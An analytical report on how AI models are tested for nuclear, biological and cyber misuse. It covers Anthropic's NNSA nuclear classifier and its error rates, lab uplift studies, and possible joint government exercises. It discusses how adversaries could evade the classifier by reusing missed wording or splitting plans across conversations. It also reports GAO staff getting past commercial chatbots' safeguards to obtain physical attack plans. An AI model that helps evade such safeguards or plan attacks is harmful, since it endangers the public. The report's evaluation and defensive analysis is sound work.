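The 96% accuracy reported in headlines depends heavily on this mix. A useless classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73% on the same test. In real use, where nearly every conversation is harmless, one that flagged nothing would be right more than 99% of the time. Separate rates for false positives and false negatives are therefore a better measure than overall accuracy.

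The classifier produced no false positives, but the test included only about 81 harmless conversations, too few to show that its false positive rate is very low. As a rule of thumb, if something does not happen in *n* tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here 3/81 is about 3.7%, so the classifier could wrongly flag as many as one in every 27 harmless conversations.

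Anthropic said the result suggested that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but 81 artificial prompts are not enough evidence for that conclusion.

The detection rate is more certain because it is based on about 219 prompts. Allowing for chance, the true rate for similar prompts is probably between 91% and 97%. That range may not apply to other kinds of questions. Anthropic generated the test from NNSA's examples and built the classifier from NNSA's indicators, so a kind of question that NNSA had not thought of would probably be missing from both.

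It is also unclear how Anthropic used the prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used them both to train the classifier and to test it, while Anthropic mentions only testing. If the same prompts were used for both, the scores are too high because the classifier was tested on examples it had already learned from. Even if Anthropic did not train on the prompts, repeatedly adjusting the classifier to do better on similar ones would have raised the scores to a lesser degree. Anthropic did not mention reserving unused prompts for a final test.

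The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful conversations. Axios first reported that it had labelled 5.2% of harmless conversations as harmful, and had to correct its story. Wrongly flagging a harmless conversation is unfair to the user, but missing a harmful one is more serious for everyone else.

How serious the misses are depends on whether they are independent. Someone developing a weapon would need many conversations. If each had a separate 5.2% chance of escaping detection, about one person in 370 would get through two undetected, and about one in 7,000 would get through three. But a careful adversary who finds wording that the classifier misses can keep using it, so their second conversation may be much less likely to be detected than their first.

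### Rare misuse and false alarms

A small false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms if real misuse is rare. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often people try to use Claude for nuclear weapons work, so suppose there are 100 attempts in every million nuclear conversations. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, it would produce about 10,000 false flags, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real.

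The next table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates. The top row uses the highest rate that is compatible with Anthropic's test.

| False-positive rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Reviewing 10,000 false flags at five minutes each would take one person about five months of full-time work. After a few weeks of reading harmless chemistry homework, that person might well miss a correct flag.

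For even half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one in 10,000 harmless conversations. To show this with 95% confidence, Anthropic would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless prompts without a mistake, roughly 370 times as many as it seems to have used. Anthropic could easily generate that many prompts, but checking them all would take a lot of NNSA specialists' time.

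### False flags in real use

Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic as an experiment, and it soon produced false positives, which it had not done in the test. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news. People asked Claude about them, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations as concerning.

Anthropic caught the mistakes through a second step, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together rather than one at a time. This made it clear that the conversations were about current events.

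A second step like this can solve much of the false-alarm problem. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 false flags in the example above and kept all 95 real ones, only 100 false flags would remain, and almost half of the remaining flags would be real. Anthropic has not published the actual figures.

News is probably the easiest case for such a review, because many people ask similar questions at the same time. A single odd conversation is harder to explain because there are no similar ones to compare it with. The review could also wrongly dismiss a real attempt that arrives among hundreds of questions about the same crisis.

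Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier catches real misuse comes from its own red-teamers. Some of them sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. Because they did not know, they could not have deliberately made their prompts easier to catch, but they were also not trying to avoid a nuclear classifier, as a serious adversary would. Anthropic called the classifier's real-world performance good but did not say how many conversations it had flagged or how many of those were real attempts at misuse.

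### Later models in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a paragraph about NNSA, and the Opus 4.6 card, published three months later, repeats it almost word for word. According to the paragraph, the partnership began in February 2024, NNSA evaluates "our AI models", and the results, which Anthropic does not publish, help Anthropic and NNSA develop safeguards. The paragraph does not name the models NNSA tested or give test dates, so readers cannot tell whether NNSA had tested, or even received, Opus 4.5 by the day of its release.

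It is also unclear how much the nuclear results influenced the decision to release a model. Anthropic's two thresholds at the time each covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The lower threshold concerned help for people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one, called CBRN-4, concerned substantial help for a state program with moderate resources. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not reach CBRN-4, but every specific reason it gave was about biology.

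It also admitted that the conclusion was less clear than it would like, partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might misuse a model and how. That comment was about state biological weapons programs, but it applies at least as well to nuclear ones.

By July 2026 Anthropic had changed its thresholds. Its card for Claude Opus 5 uses two, CB-1 and CB-2, which cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the table of contents lists no nuclear section. Under the old thresholds, a report of serious enough risks from NNSA could in principle have obliged Anthropic to strengthen its protections. It is unclear what the same report would lead Anthropic to do under the new ones.

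Anthropic also considers whether a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. This threat could still cover nuclear weapons, since Anthropic gives weapons development as an example. But it assessed Opus 5 against this threat by looking at how well the model does AI research, which is a very indirect test of whether it could help a nuclear weapons program.

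### Whether a chatbot makes a nuclear weapon more likely

The testing is worthwhile only if a chatbot could substantially help someone seeking a nuclear weapon. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that Claude has any nuclear secrets to reveal.

It is also hard to know how thorough the tests were. A model that knows nothing dangerous will give no dangerous answers, however good or bad the testers' questions are. NNSA may therefore learn very little from a clean result about whether the same questions would reveal dangerous knowledge in a more capable model.

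NNSA could address this problem by testing its questions on a model that does know the answers. Inside a classified system, specialists could give a model access to secret material, instruct it to conceal what it knows and see whether red-teamers can get it to reveal the information. If they can't, the questions need to be improved. There is no public sign that NNSA has tried this, but it has both the secret material and its own AI models.

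Anthropic justifies the work mainly by the risks of future models. It says that models are becoming more capable and that it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. On this view, it matters little whether Claude 3 Sonnet was harmless, because NNSA and Anthropic needed to learn how to work together before a more dangerous model arrived. It took them a year of red-teaming to develop even a list of indicators.

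A historical case also suggests that a model could be dangerous without access to secrets. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to Zhang and Henderson. A model trained on much of the same public information might be able to produce a similar design.

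But the same story can support the sceptics. If an undergraduate could do this fifty years ago, then a lack of knowledge has not been the main obstacle for terrorists who want a bomb, and a chatbot that supplies more knowledge may not change much.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Lawrence Livermore had already tested what outsiders could work out for themselves. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the laboratory hired a few recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from public sources. The "Nth country" was whichever state might get the bomb next. When the physicists wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons specialists told them what the result would have been. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. The government kept the report secret for decades and then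 released it with large parts removed.

Livermore's specialists played much the same role as NNSA's do with Claude. They used their secret knowledge to judge the work of the outsiders, who did not have access to it.

Unlike red-teaming, the experiment also provides a baseline, because it showed roughly what a very small team could do in about three years without AI. A modern version could measure uplift directly by giving one team a model and another only the internet, then comparing how far each got and how long it took. But it would also create several new weapon designs and a group of people who had worked them out, so NNSA might reasonably prefer to replace the physicists with an AI agent inside a classified system.

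The physicists in the 1960s were talented and had several years to work on the problem. A model would be most dangerous if it let less able people do the same work, or let an existing weapons program do it much faster. Testing whether Claude contains secret information does not measure either danger.

### Material, facilities and the limits of a weapons classifier

A nuclear weapon design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is obtaining this material, rather than learning dangerous facts. The update is based on workshops that the Forum, an industry body, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Nuclear security experts at the workshops considered the most severe outcomes to be the theft of material that could be usable in a weapon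 and the sabotage of a nuclear facility.

Workshop participants discussed civilian facilities and materials. The Forum chose this focus partly because progress on weapons development is difficult without classified information, so the workshops were not a full comparison of the two problems.

The experts identified three ways AI might help an attacker. It could combine scattered public information to find a facility's weaknesses, help plan and refine an attack, or help deceive the staff. The nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety, which was probably less risky when people had to request documents one at a time and put them together by hand.

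The Forum suggests that it may be more appropriate to focus on protecting facilities and materials than on what AI models can do. This conclusion is convenient for the Forum's members, which are AI companies, because it leaves much of the work to others. Still, it follows reasonably from the experts' view of the main obstacle. A chatbot cannot physically get past the armed guards at nuclear facilities, which already have several independent layers of protection, with the strictest around the most dangerous material.

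The argument is weaker for governments. A state with reactors or enrichment plants may already have the material, or be able to make it, but lack some of the expertise. Help with design and engineering could matter a great deal to such a state. Its program would be closer to the kind Anthropic had in mind in its old CBRN-4 threshold, and the possibility that a model could help it is a good reason for NNSA to keep testing models on weapons work.

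The classifier also has a gap in its coverage of theft and sabotage. Anthropic says NNSA's indicators flag conversations about developing nuclear weapons but not those about nuclear energy. A person planning to attack a power station might ask about its layout, suppliers and computer systems. These questions don't concern weapon design, and many could pass for an interest in nuclear energy. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking might catch some of them, but the Forum notes that harmful nuclear knowledge in this area is difficult to distinguish from threats to critical infrastructure in general.

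The Frontier Model Forum wants to develop tests for nuclear security risks that use no sensitive or classified information. Outsiders may still not see many of them. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum releases material only after careful expert review, because publications on the subject could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

### Private nuclear testers

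Amazon and Google used private testers in 2025 instead of announcing a partnership with NNSA. Amazon's contractor began its testing with the topic of acquiring and using illicit material. According to experts at the Forum's workshops, acquiring material is the hardest step for a terrorist group. If they are right, Amazon chose an important subject to test.

A private tester can also give the developer much better feedback. As long as the work stays unclassified, the tester can share every transcript, point to the sentence that worried it, and retest the model after the engineers change it. NNSA has to leave most of this out of its feedback. A company that wants to fix its model within a month may find an ordinary contractor's full transcripts more useful than a weapons laboratory's one-page summary.

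A private firm can't confirm whether a model has got past a secret step in weapon design, even if the firm employs former weapons scientists. Even for theft and sabotage, it lacks some of the information it needs, because much of what is known about how facilities protect themselves is sensitive or classified. A firm that finds a model's attack plan convincing may not know whether the plan would work or whether the facility fixed the weakness years ago.

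It makes sense for a developer to use private testers for acquisition and sabotage, and NNSA for weapon design and anything that requires secret information about particular facilities. Anthropic has said that it relies on outside partners for its nuclear assessments, but it names only NNSA in the nuclear sections of its system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

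## Biological testing at Los Alamos and elsewhere

Los Alamos has published the results of its biological study with OpenAI, but NNSA has not published results from its nuclear tests of Claude. In the Los Alamos study, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, half of them with ChatGPT's help. Those with ChatGPT did slightly better, but the groups were far too small to show whether ChatGPT was the reason.

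### The plan announced in 2024

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced the study on July 10, 2024. They wanted to measure the practical help that written tests miss. In earlier written tests, GPT-4 had given people a "mild uplift" in finding information relevant to biological threats. But OpenAI pointed out that procedures such as mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules, are much easier to describe than to carry out.

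The plan was to measure how much GPT-4o improved the experts' and novices' completion rate and accuracy on the harmless tasks. GPT-4o could also handle images and speech, so a confused novice could point a camera at the bench and ask what was wrong instead of describing it. OpenAI intended to include a real-time voice system it had not yet released.

The two partners saw the study as serving both science and safety. Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, 2024) that the company wanted its models to contribute to scientific progress. Los Alamos National Laboratory placed more emphasis on the danger that a model could help non-experts create a biological threat, and it had set up a group to assess AI risks. It also linked the study to Biden's 2023 executive order, but the work continued after Trump rescinded the order.

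### What Los Alamos found

In December 2025, seventeen months after the announcement, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The study had become smaller and simpler. It had no expert group, participants typed their questions, and OpenAI's o1 had replaced GPT-4o.

The researchers had tried voice and video first, but volunteers found them distracting and mostly used written instructions instead. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, although participants complained that o1's answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work.

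The researchers randomly gave five of the ten employees access to o1 and the internet, and gave the other five only the internet. Everyone received the same equipment and ingredients and worked alone while staff watched. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

| Result | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
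| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

All three rows favour o1, but none is strong evidence. If o1 made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one observed would still appear about a quarter of the time for the first row and half the time for each of the other two.

A study would need just over 20 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 60%. If the true rates were 60% and 80%, as in the second row, it would need about 80 in each group.

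The task was also too easy for the comparison group, a problem that more participants would not have fixed. If most people can do something with only the internet, a model has little room to improve their results. Staff made this worse by helping participants in both groups who got stuck. The researchers acknowledged this and called the work a pilot to find out whether such a study was feasible.

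Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory had described the findings less carefully. Its short article *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said they showed ways in which AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, for good or ill, but did not mention that there were only ten participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote only that their results were "consistent with" such an improvement, which is about as much as the results support.

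The results also applied to an old model, since OpenAI had released both o3 and GPT-5 by December 2025. The researchers accept that laboratory studies take weeks to months and that nobody can run one for every new model. They suggest running a few large studies to find out exactly where models help, then building automated tests of those points for later models. This is sensible, although someone would have to check periodically that the automated tests still predicted laboratory results.

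### Larger studies of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much longer trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet while attempting five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks served as a proxy for a longer and more worrying piece of work.

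Active Site, which ran the trial, reported in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the models did not have a large effect. Only about 6% of participants succeeded at all three core tasks.

That low figure creates the opposite problem from the one at Los Alamos, because when almost everyone fails, even a considerable improvement is hard to detect. A trial would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%. Active Site could learn more from the individual tasks, where about half the participants in each group succeeded, but success at one task is weaker evidence that someone could complete the whole procedure.

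Novices gained much more from language models on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

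In August 2025, OpenAI found that the best models scored within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. But in roughly the same period, models gave novices in a real laboratory no large advantage.

Poor advice from the models, as well as novices' lack of manual skill, may explain the result of the Active Site trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave incorrect advice, including about which materials and method to use. Models from 2026 were more accurate.

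This makes the trial less reassuring than it first seemed. If bad advice held the novices back, the same trial with a current model could have a very different result, though better advice might change little if the main problem was poor manual skill. Repeating the trial with newer models is the best way to find out, and it would be worth the cost.

Even a careful repeat might not reassure developers. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

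The delay matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall them. If a bench study finds a danger a year after such a model is released, the developer can do little about it. On the troubleshooting questions, OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model.

### Designing a better uplift study

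Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend starting with an explicit description of who might misuse the model and what skills and resources that person has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* divides these into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

The participants at Los Alamos only partly resembled an amateur attacker. They had no laboratory experience and worked alone, but they had a national laboratory's equipment, free ingredients and an expert to help when they got stuck. An amateur would have to find all of these, but might have far longer than the study's three days. The study could therefore overestimate what a real amateur would achieve in some respects and underestimate it in others.

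Romero-Severson and colleagues also want future studies to use tasks that few people can complete without a model and divide each task into independent stages. A participant who fails the first stage can still attempt the second, so researchers learn where people get stuck. Objective measurements at each stage are better than an observer's impression that someone did well.

Their advice on group size is weaker. They suggest that the number of people using the model should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people. They justify this number as a way to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time, but an attacker's persistence is different from a model's success rate. With 100 people, there would also be only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success. Researchers would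 need about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%.

They go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer a rich description of how people use a model, partly because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But developers do need something close to one. Many have promised to add safeguards if a model crosses a certain threshold, and to decide whether one has, they need to know roughly how large the effect is and how uncertain the estimate is. Watching people work is a better way to find out why a model helped, so a good study needs to both estimate the effect and observe how people use the model.

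#### The Commerce center's draft guide

The Commerce center is trying to establish common practices for this kind of work. On November 24, 2026, NIST published a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027, so researchers do not yet have a settled federal standard for judging uplift studies.

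The center's earlier draft on automated tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as the aims and treats adoption as voluntary.

The Los Alamos study is strongest on transparency because the researchers published every participant's daily results. It is only partly reproducible. Another laboratory could set the same task, but staff decided case by case how to help participants who were stuck, and OpenAI can withdraw a model. The study is weakest on validity because it had few participants, an easy task and no clearly defined adversary.

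The Active Site trial was stronger in these respects. Its researchers registered the trial plan before participants started, and the statistical analysis before they knew who had been in which group. This makes it harder to pick whichever result looks most interesting afterwards. They also followed CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomized medical trials. The Commerce center could reasonably adopt some of these practices.

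### What a national laboratory adds

Nothing public suggests that any part of the study with OpenAI was classified. The laboratory's 2024 announcement and 2025 article both carry LA-UR numbers, which mark them as approved for release. The researchers also published their methods and results in full. Los Alamos could have done separate classified work on the same subject, but it has not announced any.

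Los Alamos contributed technical expertise and experimental design, while OpenAI provided its models and explained how they worked. The laboratory's human-subjects review board approved the study, and the participants gave informed consent.

But other organizations can also provide these things, so a developer does not need a weapons laboratory to test a model in laboratory experiments. Active Site ran a much longer trial outside the national laboratories, with approval from an independent review board. OpenAI later worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on an evaluation in which GPT-5 repeatedly improved a standard laboratory procedure using the results of real experiments. In that evaluation, the model was solving a research problem rather than teaching a beginner, as in the Los Alamos study.

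Los Alamos had one practical advantage in that it could pay for the study from its internal research budget. OpenAI provided access to the models, and two of its employees gave technical help, but the company did not fund the work. By contrast, the Active Site trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, though the Forum and the other named funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. This conflict of interest is fairly modest, but a government laboratory can avoid it entirely.

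Secret information could matter more when choosing a study's task than during the laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that choosing the task was the main technical difficulty. A harmless stand-in task is only useful if it requires the same skills as the dangerous work it represents. Government specialists may know from intelligence which missing skills have held back foreign programs or terrorist groups. They could use that knowledge to choose a stand-in, and uncleared researchers could then run the study without being told why it was chosen.

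A national laboratory can therefore offer threat intelligence as well as lab space and biosafety, but there is no sign that anyone at Los Alamos used such intelligence to choose the task for this study.

### Other biological testing by the government

The Commerce center has tested models in biology, but the public knows much less about this work. Nobody has said whether its partners in red-teaming Claude Opus 4.6 included a DOE laboratory.

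NIST's short updates on the center mention joint testing with Britain's AI Security Institute and evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they do not describe any biological tests or refer to DOE laboratories. The laboratories could easily have contributed through the TRAINS Taskforce or the 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce, but neither arrangement is evidence that any of them did.

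Los Alamos is therefore the only DOE laboratory with a well-documented biological test of a named commercial model. The test was small, and the model is now two years old.

### Testing in the open or in secret

Published results have already helped readers understand these studies better. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one person in the internet-only group succeeded on the second attempt, but their table shows two, which matches their total. Readers can correct this minor error because the researchers printed every participant's results. The SecureBio and RAND analysis of participants' conversations was far more important. Without those conversations, people might have continued to treat the Active Site trial as evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was the only thing stopping novices.

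Openness also encourages other scientists to do better work. In *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher praised the Los Alamos study for measuring hands-on laboratory skill and announced plans to form a small team to run similar studies.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments and deserve the same scrutiny as any other. Scientists should ask what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The Los Alamos evaluation measured a few employees attempting a harmless task with expert help available, which supports the claim that such a study is feasible. If the laboratory had classified the details and published only its July 2025 article, outsiders would have read that AI can uplift novices but could not have learned how many novices took part.

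The case for secrecy is that a study can also help an attacker. A published result may show which tasks a model makes easier and which of its advice is reliable. This saves an attacker less effort if the model is already public, since he can ask it himself. But he cannot easily find out where beginners usually fail, because that takes many volunteers and months of laboratory time. Results from a version without safeguards are also more sensitive, since he can't normally try that version.

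Details that would help an attacker would often help a developer too. Romero-Severson and colleagues noticed that models gave poor guidance on some equipment, and suggested that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This would be a crude safeguard, because students ask the same questions, but the idea depended on a record of where people got stuck.

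How much to publish should depend on how close the stand-in is to a real threat. The Los Alamos task was common and safe, so there was little reason to withhold details. The Active Site trial was a harder case, and its researchers asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to weigh the risks before publishing. Such a board can approve publication of the design, the number of participants and the overall results while restricting the more sensitive records to trusted researchers.

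A test that uses intelligence about a real biological weapons program should stay secret, along with most of its results. The agency running it could still publish its statistical methods and the number of participants, and ask scientists with security clearances at another institution to review the rest. These steps would reveal little to an attacker and make it harder for an agency to present a ten-person pilot as conclusive.

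## Whether these venues could host joint exercises across several domains

NNSA's tests of Claude covered nuclear and radiological risks, the Los Alamos study covered biology, and the government's new classified benchmark covers hacking. An attacker might need expertise in more than one of these fields. The national laboratories employ specialists in all three and have secure places for them to work, so in principle they could test a model on a plan that combines fields. No one has publicly reported doing so with a frontier model.

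### What a joint exercise is for

In a joint multi-domain exercise, specialists from several fields use the same model to work through one scenario whose steps fall in different fields. They might start with a computer intrusion and end with a biological or nuclear problem, using what they learn in each step in the next. The organizers then judge how much the model helped with the plan as a whole.

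Agencies that test a model separately and exchange reports can miss the risk from a plan that spans several fields, because the model's help with each step may look tolerable on its own. Suppose a plan has three steps, each in a different field, and a group without AI has a 20% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If a model doubles the chance at every step to 40%, the chance of completing the plan rises to 6.4%, eight times as high. The specialists in each field would see only the chance for their own step double, and it would still be fairly low.

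The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the group gets one try at each. It can also show that a plan is less likely to succeed than separate tests suggest. If a model raised the chance of success to 80% at two steps but left the third at 1%, two teams of specialists would report alarming results, but the plan would still fail at least 99 times in 100.

Separate tests also leave out the connections between steps. A specialist normally receives a problem within one field, but in a real plan someone has to notice when a fact from one step makes another easier or unnecessary. Attackers used to need a recruit from each field to do this. A language model is trained on text from all these fields, so it may be more useful for connecting the steps than for any single step.

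Safeguards may have the same weakness. Anthropic's nuclear classifier looks for conversations about weapons development, and other filters look for other subjects. Someone who spread a plan over several conversations might not say enough in any one of them to set off a filter.

### Whether anyone has run one

The agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce have planned joint red-teaming exercises since 2024, but NIST did not mention a completed one when it updated its announcement in May 2026. Even if the agencies have completed one, it may have covered only one domain, since "joint" can mean that several agencies worked on the same domain.

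The taskforce's membership is also a poor guide to who would take part in a joint exercise. One member, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, had as its representatives an applied research psychologist and the head of its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). They are sensible choices for designing a test of a language model, but the laboratory would have to send other people to judge a model's answers about pathogens or reactors.

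The center's published joint work covers one field at a time. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of a Chinese model that the center ran with Britain's AI Security Institute, which covered only cyber skills. DualChem, the center's benchmark with Scale AI, covers only chemistry. Scale signed the research agreement behind DualChem in February 2025, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), and published the benchmark twenty months later. Some of that time may have gone to other things, but the gap suggests that even an unclassified test in one field can take a while to arrange.

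The joint red-team exercises mentioned in Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, are part of partnerships for protecting AI technology from theft. The red team would therefore probably attack a company's defences, and would not necessarily ask its model for help with a weapon.

The nearest public example comes from GAO, the congressional watchdog. *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests that GAO staff ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Each product helped them plan a physical attack in under 12 hours. Two of the plans involved explosives, and two targeted the electrical grid. The products' safeguards reacted every time, but the staff always got around them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were feasible.

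The information was not new, but the products could combine it within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO did not test a chain of cyber, biological and nuclear steps, and its plans apparently needed little advanced science. But its staff used products that anyone can buy, and they judged complete plans, including the target and timing, which is closer to a joint exercise than a set of exam questions would be.

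It is quite possible that TRAINS has run an exercise in a classified venue without announcing it, since the Commerce center has not said what most of its evaluations covered.

### What the laboratories already have

The table lists the main people and facilities that an exercise could draw on.

| Resource | What it can test | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's nuclear specialists and classified computing | Whether a model's answers about nuclear or radiological weapons are right | Yes |
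| Biologists and bench space at Los Alamos | Whether people can do harmless laboratory work better with a model | No sign that the study with OpenAI was |
| Mjölnir testbed, Livermore | Whether an attacker can manipulate an AI model used in the energy sector, or extract data from it | Not stated; open to utilities and vendors |
| Stormbreaker testbed, Livermore | How well a language model or agent can attack or defend power systems | Not stated; open to utilities and other organizations |
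| Simulated water plant, PNNL | How well a model can imitate a cyber attack on a plant | Not stated; Anthropic published some results |

Lawrence Livermore built both power-system testbeds with the Department of Energy's cybersecurity and emergency office (CESER). They launched Mjölnir in April 2026, as described in the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Users upload an AI model that helps to plan or run part of the energy system, then attack it in various ways. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something else fails. Users can also compare several models to see which is most robust and by how much.

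In Mjölnir, the AI model is the target of the attack, but a joint exercise would mainly need to test a model that helps the attacker. Stormbreaker, which followed in July, is better suited to that. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), its users can assess how well language models and agents support defenders and how adversaries might use these systems.

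Stormbreaker offers two methods that would be useful well beyond power systems. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one part of the setup, such as the instructions or the available tools, keeps the rest the same and measures the difference. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The organizers of a joint exercise could use limit discovery to find which step of a plan stops the model, and configuration transfer to check whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because it lacked a tool.

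PNNL's water plant is the only one of these three facilities with a published account of a test on a named frontier model. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how, in summer 2025, PNNL researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate cyber attacks on a detailed water treatment plant simulation that they run for CISA. The researchers wrote software that let Claude turn plain English instructions into a chain of actions on the plant's computers.

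PNNL estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours with Claude instead of several weeks. When a tool the researchers had supplied stopped working, Claude used a different known technique to get the same result. The aim was defensive, because an operator who can repeat an attack quickly can check whether a repair has worked. Anthropic wrote that neither party could have done the experiment alone, because it had the model and PNNL had the expertise and the plant.

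The three-hour figure is an estimate from one project, and skilled people had prepared the tools beforehand. It measures how much faster experts can work with Claude, so it cannot show what a less able attacker would achieve. Still, the project is a useful precedent for the cyber part of a joint exercise because Claude had to act on a realistic system and deal with a failure, which a written test would not have required.

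Both Livermore testbeds are probably unclassified, at least in the versions offered to outsiders, because DOE would otherwise have to give security clearances to staff at every utility that wanted to use them. Livermore could perhaps install a second copy of Stormbreaker on a classified network. Moving PNNL's plant would be harder if it includes physical equipment.

No single laboratory has a public record of testing AI in all three fields. Livermore has weapons designers and the power-system testbeds. Los Alamos has weapons designers, a classified computer that has run an OpenAI model, and experience with a biological study. PNNL has the water plant but is not one of NNSA's laboratories, so it may not have access to NNSA's new Secret/Restricted Data cloud. A joint exercise would therefore have to bring people together at one site or connect several sites, and secrecy rules would constrain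 either arrangement.

### Separate secrecy systems and networks

Different rules apply to nuclear, intelligence and biological information. Secret Restricted Data requires a Q clearance, much of what the NSA's cyber specialists know is in intelligence compartments, and biological information has no special category.

These rules make some people easier to bring in than others. A nuclear specialist's Q clearance also covers classified biology, so a biology team may only have to show that the specialist has a need to know. A biologist with a Top Secret clearance would still have to obtain a Q for nuclear work. Both would need approval to access compartmented information.

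Companies have fewer people to send. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects clearances for private staff to remain slow and the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. Hersman, a GovAI researcher, used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. She proposes a permanent "AI Threat Fusion Center" with a core of cleared experts. Others could receive one-time briefings on particular secrets when a task required it.

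One-time briefings would suit an exercise well, because it lasts days rather than years. Participants would still need an underlying clearance, and each agency would have to agree to share its secrets with the others' staff.

The information is also stored on separate networks. A nuclear specialist's notes may be on an NNSA system that the NSA's staff cannot use, and a reviewer has to approve anything transferred between the two agencies' systems. If approval takes a day at each step, a scenario that the players could finish in a week might last a month. NNSA's new cloud does not solve this, because it can only hold information classified up to Secret, and the intelligence may be Top Secret.

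The organizers could instead put the model on one isolated system, have the agencies approve that system for all three kinds of information, and bring everyone to the same room. This is probably the simplest solution technically, but every agency would have to trust the others' security officers with its most sensitive material.

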